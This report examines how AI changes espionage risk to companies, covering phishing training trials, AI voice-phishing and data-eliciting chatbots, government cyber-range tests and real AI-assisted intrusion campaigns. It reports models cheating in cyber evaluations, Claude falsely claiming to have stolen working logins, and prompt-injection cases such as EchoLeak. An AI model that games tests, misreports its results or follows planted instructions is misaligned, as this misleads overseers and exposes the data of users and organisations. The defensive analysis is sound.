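On the other hand, an attacker needs to deceive only one person. Suppose fifty people can open a secret file, and each receives an email that has a 5 percent chance of capturing their login. The formula for the number of holders gives a 92 percent chance that at least one login is lost. But if each person also has a 10 percent chance of reporting the email, the chance of at least one report is 99.5 percent. The outcome then depends on whether the security staff act on the report before the attacker uses the login.

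### Training staff

Most large organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Trial results vary widely. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of such training, susceptibility dropped by 52 percent within six to eight months, but at least 35.5 percent of employees fell for a simulated email at some point in the year.

Training may not explain all of that fall. About a quarter of employees were on leave in any given week of the summer, and many emails went unread until they returned. The researchers tried to correct for such effects but say they couldn't remove them completely. They also found that new employees accounted for about a quarter of the successful deceptions at a time when they made up less than 10 percent of the workforce, which suggests that companies should train people in their first weeks.

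*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing campaigns, lists several older trials. In one from 2013, 976 people who had reacted unsafely to an email one week did not do so the next. This is weak evidence that training works, because someone who clicks on one email in five will usually ignore the next one even without training. A 2017 trial had a better design because it included a group that got no training. Ten days later, people who had learned to stop and think about a request did better than both that group and people who had learned a list of rules.

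The largest controlled trials found the least benefit from phishing training. Grant Ho and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months and reported in 2025 that training lowered the rate at which they fell for simulated phishing emails by less than two percentage points. Daniele Lain and colleagues ran a 15-month trial with more than 14,000 employees of a company and found that lessons shown to employees after they clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make them more resistant. In the same trial, warnings attached to suspicious emails did help, and reports from staff let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly.

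Even the 52 percent reduction would not protect a widely shared secret. In the example with fifty people, cutting each person's risk from 5 to 2.5 percent lowers the chance of losing at least one login from 92 to 72 percent. Teaching people to report suspicious emails quickly may help more than trying to stop every click.

### AI that reads incoming mail

AI can also check messages for deception before employees see them. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 363 phishing emails, most of them written by AI, and it recognised 97 percent. It did best when asked directly whether an email was suspicious rather than what the email was for. It recognised all nine emails written by human experts but only 81 percent of ordinary phishing emails from online databases.

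It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. With so few, the true rate could be as high as 15 percent, and a company could not use a filter that blocked that share of its genuine email.

Even a filter that rarely flags genuine emails can produce mostly false alarms. Bethany's university delivered about 335,000 emails a day, and about 16 attacks a day got past its defences. If an AI filter caught all 16 and wrongly flagged one genuine email in a thousand, it would flag about 335 harmless emails a day, so 95 percent of its alarms would be false. It is therefore better to put a warning above a flagged email than to delete it, because a mistake does less harm.

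Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion. An email from a colleague's stolen account has a genuine address, which was also the sign Bethany's respondents trusted most. To catch such an email, a filter would have to assess whether the request is normal for that colleague, and it would need information about how the two people usually work together. An AI system with access to both mailboxes might have that information.

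Companies that provide AI models could try to stop them from writing phishing emails. This is difficult because a good phishing email looks just like a normal business email, and only the sender's intention makes it harmful.

### Telephone calls

In a deceptive telephone call, the caller can answer questions and respond to doubts, but every call used to need a human caller. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built a system that makes such calls by itself, described in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). One program turns the other person's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program speaks it.

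The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company, and varied how clearly they warned them beforehand. Each participant had a page of company information and took three calls from the system. One call was an attempt to get confidential information: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. In total, 124 of the 240 participants gave it away.

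| Instructions to the participants | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 |
| The same, with examples of what is confidential | 23 of 60 |
| The same, plus news that callers had deceived the company before | 20 of 60 |

These participants had little reason to be careful, since the secrets were fictional and nobody could lose a job for revealing them. Some may have thought they were being paid to be helpful. They had also heard the warnings only minutes before the calls, whereas a real employee's last training may have been months earlier. So the numbers don't measure how often real secretaries would give in, but the steady fall suggests that clear examples help more than a general instruction to be careful.

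Each AI call, successful or not, cost about 39 cents. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that the cost per success ranged from 50 cents with people who had heard no warning to $1.16 with those who had heard the strongest warning. No human callers took part, so the experiment can't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person.

The system paused for about two seconds before replying, interrupted people who were spelling out a password, and once introduced itself by the participant's own name. When the researchers later revealed that the callers were AI, 82 percent of participants said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. Many had given the information anyway. People are used to automated calls from banks and delivery companies, so a caller may not need to sound human to seem legitimate.

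#### Imitated colleagues

The telephone system used ready-made voices and posed as strangers. Imitating someone the employee knows should be more effective, and has become easy. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time. They recognised an artificial voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

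The best-known case happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee doubted an email about a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million. A fake finance chief could ask for a confidential file in the same way. Nobody appears to have run a large trial in which staff receive calls from imitated colleagues, partly because it would mean copying real people's voices and deceiving those who trust them.

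#### Calling back

A call-back rule requires an employee who gets a sensitive request to end the conversation and call the supposed sender on a number from the company's own directory. The rule works however good the imitation is, because the employee doesn't rely on contact details supplied by the person making the request. When participants asked Figueiredo's system for contact details to check its story, it made some up.

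Of the 116 participants who did not disclose the information, 48 put the caller off by offering to transfer the call or asking them to email the request. This is easier than refusing because it doesn't require deciding whether the caller is lying. The experiment didn't test a formal call-back rule, and such a rule can fail if managers get annoyed when people follow it.

Asking a question that only the real person could answer is a quicker check. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This check fails if the answer is in an email account that the attacker has already broken into.

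### Chatbots that ask questions

Emails and calls usually contain one request, which can make the target suspicious. Elicitation avoids a single obvious request by spreading the questions through an ordinary conversation. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot can do this.

Researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of three language models and four sets of instructions. The first set produced an ordinary assistant. The second told the chatbot to ask for personal information openly, and the third told it to help with the user's request before asking. The fourth told it to respond with sympathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences and promise confidentiality.

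The chatbots told to ask for personal information collected significantly more of it than the ordinary one. The sympathetic version collected the most, although the researchers had expected the helpful version to. Its users rated it almost as safe and trustworthy as the ordinary chatbot in many respects, so most of them probably didn't notice that it was collecting information. The largest of the three models seemed to get more information from people than the smaller ones, without making them much more suspicious.

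The participants gave away facts about themselves, not their employers, and an engineer may guard a production process more carefully than their own age or hobbies. But people already paste work problems into chatbots for help, so an attacker who offered a free assistant for some specialised task could receive details of their work without asking many questions.

The trial also covered only a single conversation. Persuading someone to pass on secrets for months is closer to recruiting an insider, and none of the experiments described here tested anything similar.

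Call-back rules don't protect against a chatbot that never claims to be a colleague and never asks for anything that sounds sensitive. An employer can offer staff a good assistant of its own and block unknown ones on work computers, but it can't control what they type into their phones at home.

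## Tests of AI against company networks and workplace assistants

An attacker who tricks an employee out of a login can open only what that employee can open, and the secret is often elsewhere on the network. Getting from the first account to a protected file takes a skilled person hours, days or weeks. In 2026 AI models began to do this without human help on simulated networks, so there are now direct measurements of AI's ability to carry out intrusions.

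### From first access to a protected file

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. Their standard catalogue is MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques, which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used to classify real attacks that involved AI. In general terms, an intruder who wants a document has to:

1. get a foothold on one machine or account
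2. find out what else is on the network
3. gain greater privileges, such as an administrator's
4. move to other machines
5. find the document
6. copy it out.

Intruders usually go through the second, third and fourth stages several times. A company with compartments requires another round for each boundary, but a single round may be enough if one administrator's password gives access to everything.

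If crossing one boundary takes eight steps and each step works 90 percent of the time, an intruder will cross one boundary 43 percent of the time (0.9^8) but four boundaries only 3 percent of the time (0.9^32). If each step works 97 percent of the time, those figures rise to 78 and 38 percent. A modest gain in reliability at each step therefore makes a large difference to a long attack.

This calculation assumes that the intruder cannot retry a failed step. A step that works half the time has a 97 percent chance of working at least once in five tries, so an intruder who can retry freely will get through most boundaries eventually. Compartments work much better when somebody monitors them. If each of the 32 steps has a 3 percent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 62 percent.

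### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence. Testers connect an AI agent to the network, give it a goal and some tools, and let it work until it succeeds or uses up its budget. The budget is usually a number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a test network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts without a login and has to reach a protected database. AISI planted a route of 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The planted route lets AISI give a model credit for partial progress, but it guarantees that a way in exists, which a real attacker can't count on.

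Scores from such tests need checking, because a model that reaches the goal through a loophole in the test has not shown that it could break into a real network. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

### The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

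OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes later results in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

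AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. They completed nearly all the longest tasks in the set, so AISI needed harder tests to distinguish between strong models.

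### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built so far. AISI built it to test whether a model can break into a carefully designed company network that has no planted attack route, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

AISI's cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for corporate work, network management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. AISI tested three OpenAI models, telling them to gain administrative control of the research zone and giving them no other guidance.

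| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported these successes on 1 December. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network and had expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, but even at that rate an attacker who made two runs would very likely succeed at least once.

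The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters because defenders find it much harder to prepare for a method invented during an attack than for a known one.

A median run costs about a sixth of the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker. By the earlier calculation, a crime syndicate could match the labour of a state's routine operation if a week of expert work cost it $192. GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper than that if Zero Energy would take a human expert at least a week, which is a guess.

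#### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. Criminals using the public versions would have to get around these safeguards, which is sometimes possible. AISI found a way to defeat all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests in six hours, although OpenAI then updated them. Safeguards also do little to control models that anyone can download and modify. In 2026 AISI found that recent models of this kind performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if that gap stays the same, attackers could download a comparable model between March and June 2027.

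A setup mistake gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They had no login, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. The results therefore show more about moving around inside a network than about getting into it. This limitation matters less for espionage, because an attacker with an employee's stolen login also starts inside. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

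The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team was watching them. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, which most companies have, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

AISI describes the results as a lower bound, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve them. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

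### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Long operations with several stages | 27% | 59% |
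| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The first test, FrontierCyber, uses current products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unreported flaws, including one in a widely used open-source database system. That flaw could give an attacker on the same network access to the system's data, which in some companies would be the confidential information itself. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the products' makers and has withheld the details.

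Irregular grouped the challenges by expected difficulty, and neither model solved any in the top group. But GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "hard" challenges and only 30 percent of the "medium" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve. Models may therefore soon solve some in the top group.

Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model beat the Zero Energy network in every completed run. Zero Energy follows many standard security practices, but it was probably easier to attack because it was new and nobody had attacked it before. The best-protected commercial products have been under attack by researchers for years, and their makers have fixed the flaws that researchers found.

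The distinction also affects how to read OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. AISI's results support the rating mainly under the second condition.

### What these tests leave out

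#### Detection

GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly better at hiding. Hiding may matter more to a spy, because a company that discovers an intrusion can change its passwords, abandon a bid or warn its partners, which takes away much of the stolen information's value. An extortionist who plans to reveal the theft anyway needs to stay hidden only until the copying is finished.

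If an operation has to evade detection at three independent points, with a 52 percent chance of success at each, it gets past all three about 14 percent of the time. The 52 percent is Irregular's average over a few set tasks, so this calculation is only an illustration. None of these tests included a security team that could investigate an alarm and lock the models out.

Many real companies may not notice an intruder either. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends teams of human specialists to attack organisations that have agreed to it. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two such exercises, in which the teams gained extensive control of both networks. Only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest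 that a range without defenders is more realistic than it sounds.

#### Unfamiliar systems

AISI built its ranges mostly from common business software, which a model can learn a great deal about in training. A manufacturer may also have machine controllers from the 1990s and programs that one retired engineer wrote, and nobody outside the company has documentation for them.

Unfamiliar technology will probably slow an AI intruder down, but a company would be unwise to rely on it as a defence. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April Mythos Preview failed to complete it, and got stuck in the part that uses ordinary office technology. Help Net Security reported in May that the model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The Astra models' experiments on Zero Energy also suggest that a model can work out how something behaves without having read about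 it.

#### Recognising which file matters

The agent in a range is given a specific target. In The Last Ones it has to reach a particular database, and in Zero Energy it has to take control of the research zone. It never has to work out which of many documents contains the secret. Real archives are full of drafts, outdated versions and projects with uninformative codenames, and the most important file may have a name that doesn't show its importance.

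Thieves can tolerate more false positives than defenders can, though. Suppose a research zone holds 2 million documents, of which 20 matter. A model that recognises 90 percent of those and wrongly selects one in every thousand of the rest will pick 18 useful documents and about 2,000 useless ones. A defender would ignore alarms that were wrong that often, but a thief can copy all the selected documents and sort them later, as the Stasi did with its informants' material.

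To test this properly, researchers could fill a simulated network with a realistic archive from a company that no longer exists. They would ask the agent to find the current version of a manufacturing process without telling it the project's name, and have the company's former engineers judge what it found. They would also need to count how many files it opened, because monitoring software can detect one account reading thousands of documents.

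### Assistants that can read across compartments

An intruder may not have to search a company's files if the company has an AI assistant that has already indexed them. When an employee asks such an assistant a question, software usually searches the company's emails, documents and chats for related passages, and a language model then uses those passages to write an answer. The assistant is useful because it can draw on material that the employee would never have found.

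#### Loose permissions

Some assistants can read only what the person asking is allowed to open, but many companies have given staff access to far more than they need. For example, someone may have shared a folder with the whole company years ago for a single meeting and then forgotten about it. The folder stayed private only because nobody knew it was there. Once an assistant can search it, an intern who asks an innocent question about production costs may get an answer drawn from the board's plans to close a factory.

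Other assistants have their own accounts, with wider access than the people who use them. The company then relies on the assistant to control what each user can find out. Someone with a stolen login could ask it about the project, which would help with the hardest part of the theft, knowing where to look. But the question would also leave a record, and an odd question may be easier to notice than an ordinary file search.

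#### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, but so far they can't guarantee that it always will. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out in 2025 that the danger comes from combining access to private information, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. An assistant that handles email often has all three.

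Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering a question, it could pass confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025, after Microsoft had repaired it on its own servers. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

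EchoLeak did not require a stolen login or a deceived employee, so staff training would not have prevented it. Dividing information into compartments would have limited the damage, because Copilot could reveal only what the employee using it could read.

The success rate of prompt injection depends on the assistant and its defences. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested agents that use email, calendars and other tools in *AgentDojo* (2024). Planted instructions worked against the best agents in less than a quarter of cases, and adding a separate program to detect them cut the rate to 8 percent. Those agents are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. But even at 8 percent, an attacker who made thirty independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

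#### Assistants that judge email

An assistant can also fall for a phishing email written for people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how often this happens when an assistant decides by itself whether to follow the links in an email. The test used 11 models and 10 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its assistant. Each model judged 2,000 invented emails with each prompt, and half of the emails were phishing.

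GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, accepted fewer than 1 percent of the phishing emails when instructed to put security first, and 97 percent when instructed to put efficiency first. A company might prioritise efficiency in its instructions without thinking about security, since efficiency is usually the reason for buying an assistant.

Litvak then instructed the models to look for specific warning signs, above all a mismatch between the sender's address and the address of the link. With the best version of these instructions, 93.7 percent of the phishing emails were caught and 3.8 percent of the legitimate ones were wrongly blocked. When attackers made the two addresses match, the share of phishing emails caught fell by up to half. The models had followed their instructions correctly, and many of their explanations cited the matching addresses as proof that the email was genuine. Narrow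 instructions also made some models worse, by up to 19 percentage points, because those models stopped considering other signs.

These figures come from artificial emails, and the addresses matched in 98.4 percent of the legitimate ones. Real companies often send links to other firms' websites, so the rate of wrongly blocked email would be higher in practice. Even a rate of 3.8 percent would be unworkable for many organisations. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, it would have meant blocking more than 12,000 genuine emails a day.

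Copies of the same assistant also tend to make the same mistakes. If fifty employees receive a deceptive email, some will probably be suspicious and one may report it, whereas fifty copies of an assistant with the same instructions may all accept it. An attacker can also buy the same product and practise on it in private first, which is impossible with a company's staff.

### What defenders gain

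#### Finding and repairing flaws

A model that can break into a product can also help the product's maker find the weakness first. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

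The number of repairs doesn't show how much safer the software is, because that depends on how many flaws remain. A thousand repairs would help very little if there were another hundred thousand flaws. One reason for optimism is that attackers and defenders use similar models, which probably tend to find the same flaws, so a software maker who searches first would remove the ones that attackers are most likely to find. Makers also have the source code of their products, which attackers often lack.

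A repair protects a company only after the company installs it. Until then, it may help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. If AI cuts the time this takes from two weeks to a day, a company that installs updates once a month is in danger for about four weeks instead of about two. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI had changed the risk for all organisations. The agency advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing repairs within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

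Many companies will find that hard. An update may stop a production line or break an old program, so one person has to test it and another has to approve the interruption. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues for similar reasons that AI currently favours attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If a defender's AI agent crashes a server, it shuts down part of the business, while an attacker whose agent does the same may lose only one opportunity.

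Small suppliers and volunteer software projects have the least capacity to keep up, and larger companies depend on both. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that a coalition of private companies give them tools, money and expert help. Large companies would benefit too, because an intruder who can't break into a manufacturer directly may get in through the firm that maintains its heating system.

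AI can also find mistakes in how a company has set up its systems. AISI used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the cloud platform it uses for research. Misconfigured systems were among the weaknesses that RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit. A company can fix misconfigurations the same day because it doesn't need to wait for a software maker to repair them.

#### Segmentation

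The two Astra models reached Zero Energy's research zone even though it was separated from the network's other zones, a practice called segmentation. This is not good evidence that segmentation has stopped working, because the setup error had let the models bypass part of it and nobody was watching the boundaries between zones.

Segmentation slows an intruder and also helps the people monitoring the network. On an undivided network, any computer may contact any other, so one more connection attracts no attention. If the research zone normally receives connections from only three machines, a connection from a fourth is worth investigating at once. RAND's third security level applies the same idea to messages between teams. The response has to be fast, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run was short enough to fit between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

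#### Limits on what assistants may read

The safest rule is that an assistant can never read anything the person asking isn't allowed to read. The company also has to remove old permissions that nobody needs. An AI system can help by listing folders that are open to everyone and appear to contain sensitive material, but that system also needs close protection.

A company can defend against prompt injection by removing one of Willison's three conditions. For example, it might use one assistant for email from outside, with no access to confidential files, and another for confidential files, with no way to send anything out. Neither assistant can then leak the files, even if it obeys planted instructions. Asking an employee to approve each outgoing message is a weaker protection, because people who approve fifty harmless messages a day tend to stop reading them.

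Such limits make assistants less useful. A salesperson wants one that can read a customer's email, look up the confidential price list and draft a reply, which requires all three conditions at once. At RAND's invented company, an assistant confined to Dr. Chen's compartment could not tell her how the training recipe depends on her data, so she would still have to ask her manager.

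## Reports of real operations that used AI

Nobody was guarding the test networks or stood to lose anything if they were breached. AI companies have published accounts of people using their models against real organisations. The most disputed account concerns a spying campaign in September 2025.

### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*.

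The operators got past Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
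| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested programs to exploit them | Approved each attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of logins on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to copy out |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

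In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes checking and approving its work. Copying and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that Claude gathered tens of thousands of internal records and documents about a victim's systems, and that a person then directed the final download.

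Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If so, one operator could in principle do as much as five to ten people working by hand. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimates in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people. RAND assumes the same number of professionals for a crime syndicate.

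The percentage leaves out the software that divided each attack into tasks and handed them to copies of Claude. People built that software, and Klein called it the hardest part of the system. Building it makes more sense for 30 targets than for one. Attackers may no longer need to build it, because Anthropic reported a year later that anyone can download software that does much of the same job.

Claude also claimed to have obtained working logins when it hadn't, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Attackers can quickly test a login, although the victim's security staff may notice the failed attempts. It takes longer to discover that a document is unimportant, because somebody who knows the subject has to read it.

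None of the cyber ranges tested whether a model can tell which files are valuable. GTG-1002 relied on Claude to identify valuable files, but Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude chose well.

### What outside researchers doubted

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* raises the same problem. Klein answered that Anthropic had given the indicators privately to technology firms and research laboratories with which it has sharing agreements. That may have helped those organisations defend themselves, but outsiders still couldn't use the indicators to judge the report.

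Beaumont also pointed out that the techniques were ordinary and that existing security products can detect them. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, but finds this concerning because a less skilled group could get them too. The two views are compatible, since a company with good monitoring might have caught this intruder, but many companies don't have it.

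Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard software could have done anyway. Anthropic hasn't fully answered this. It cites the operation's peak activity of thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. This shows that nobody was typing each request, but ordinary scanning programs are also much faster than people. Better evidence would be a list of the decisions Claude made that a fixed program could not have made. Guru and colleagues provide a little of this evidence when they write that Claude adapted to unexpected systems.

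Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model even though it was likely to be caught. She suggested that the group wanted publicity. In later cases, several other groups with good reason to hide also used Claude, which makes the choice less puzzling. They may have preferred the best tool they could get.

Anthropic's report still has little independent confirmation. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the security catalogue MITRE ATT&CK, lists more than two dozen techniques that the group used, but all of them come from that report.

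### A Russian campaign against drone makers and ministries

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. For at least several of the cases, it includes the technical indicators that critics said were missing from the earlier report. The main espionage case is GTG-20006, an operation with a Russian-speaking operator. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

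The operation targeted more than 20 ministries, embassies, think tanks, defence companies and other organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attackers copied mail records from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests such as Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Microsoft had described the same hotel attacks in July 2026, so this part of the account doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

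The attackers also stole industrial secrets. They exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Within several days they had worked out the system's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Anthropic says the attackers used AI throughout the operation, so AI may have helped them understand what they stole. But nobody knows how long the same analysis would have taken without AI, or whether a Russian manufacturer has used the result.

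AI also made detection less of a setback for the attackers. When a security product began detecting the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection. Defenders have long relied on detection to slow attackers down, because a person had to write new tools. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now "at least in theory" rebuild their tools faster than defenders can respond, but it gives no timings to show whether this happens in practice.

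People still chose every target. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions in the report. Someone who knows which drone company to attack may do more damage than an autonomous system that attacks hundreds of companies at random.

### Has AI closed the gap between states and individuals?

Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Its evidence is mostly the number of organisations that small groups managed to attack.

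| Operation | Attackers | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state group | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Russia-aligned group | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included students | About 50 | Data or access from at least three |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Access to at least 14 |

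The activist, who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026, got into at least a third of the organisations on the list. But many of the targets ran ordinary websites, which are easier to break into than a defence ministry's systems. The figures therefore reflect how easy the targets were to break into more than the attackers' relative skill.

The activist's use of the data is more impressive. One person took records of party donors and members and a mailbox of 15,000 messages, then combined them with older stolen data in a search engine that finds supporters of a political movement by name. Building such a search engine would once have been a substantial software project.

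The activist also used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI model and charge the use to an account, for a month. The earlier calculation was based on an attacker paying for the AI labour needed to match a stronger class of attacker, but someone with a stolen key can use that labour for free until the owner notices the bill.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, started with a single stolen login token and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

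Press accounts have made the Chinese-speaking group sound less expert than it was. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes the group's work on software flaws to "two Chinese undergraduates". Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates, but the group had other operators too. One of the two had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The group's AI agents found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. This is evidence that AI multiplies the output of people with some training, but it is much weaker evidence that AI lets people without training do the same work.

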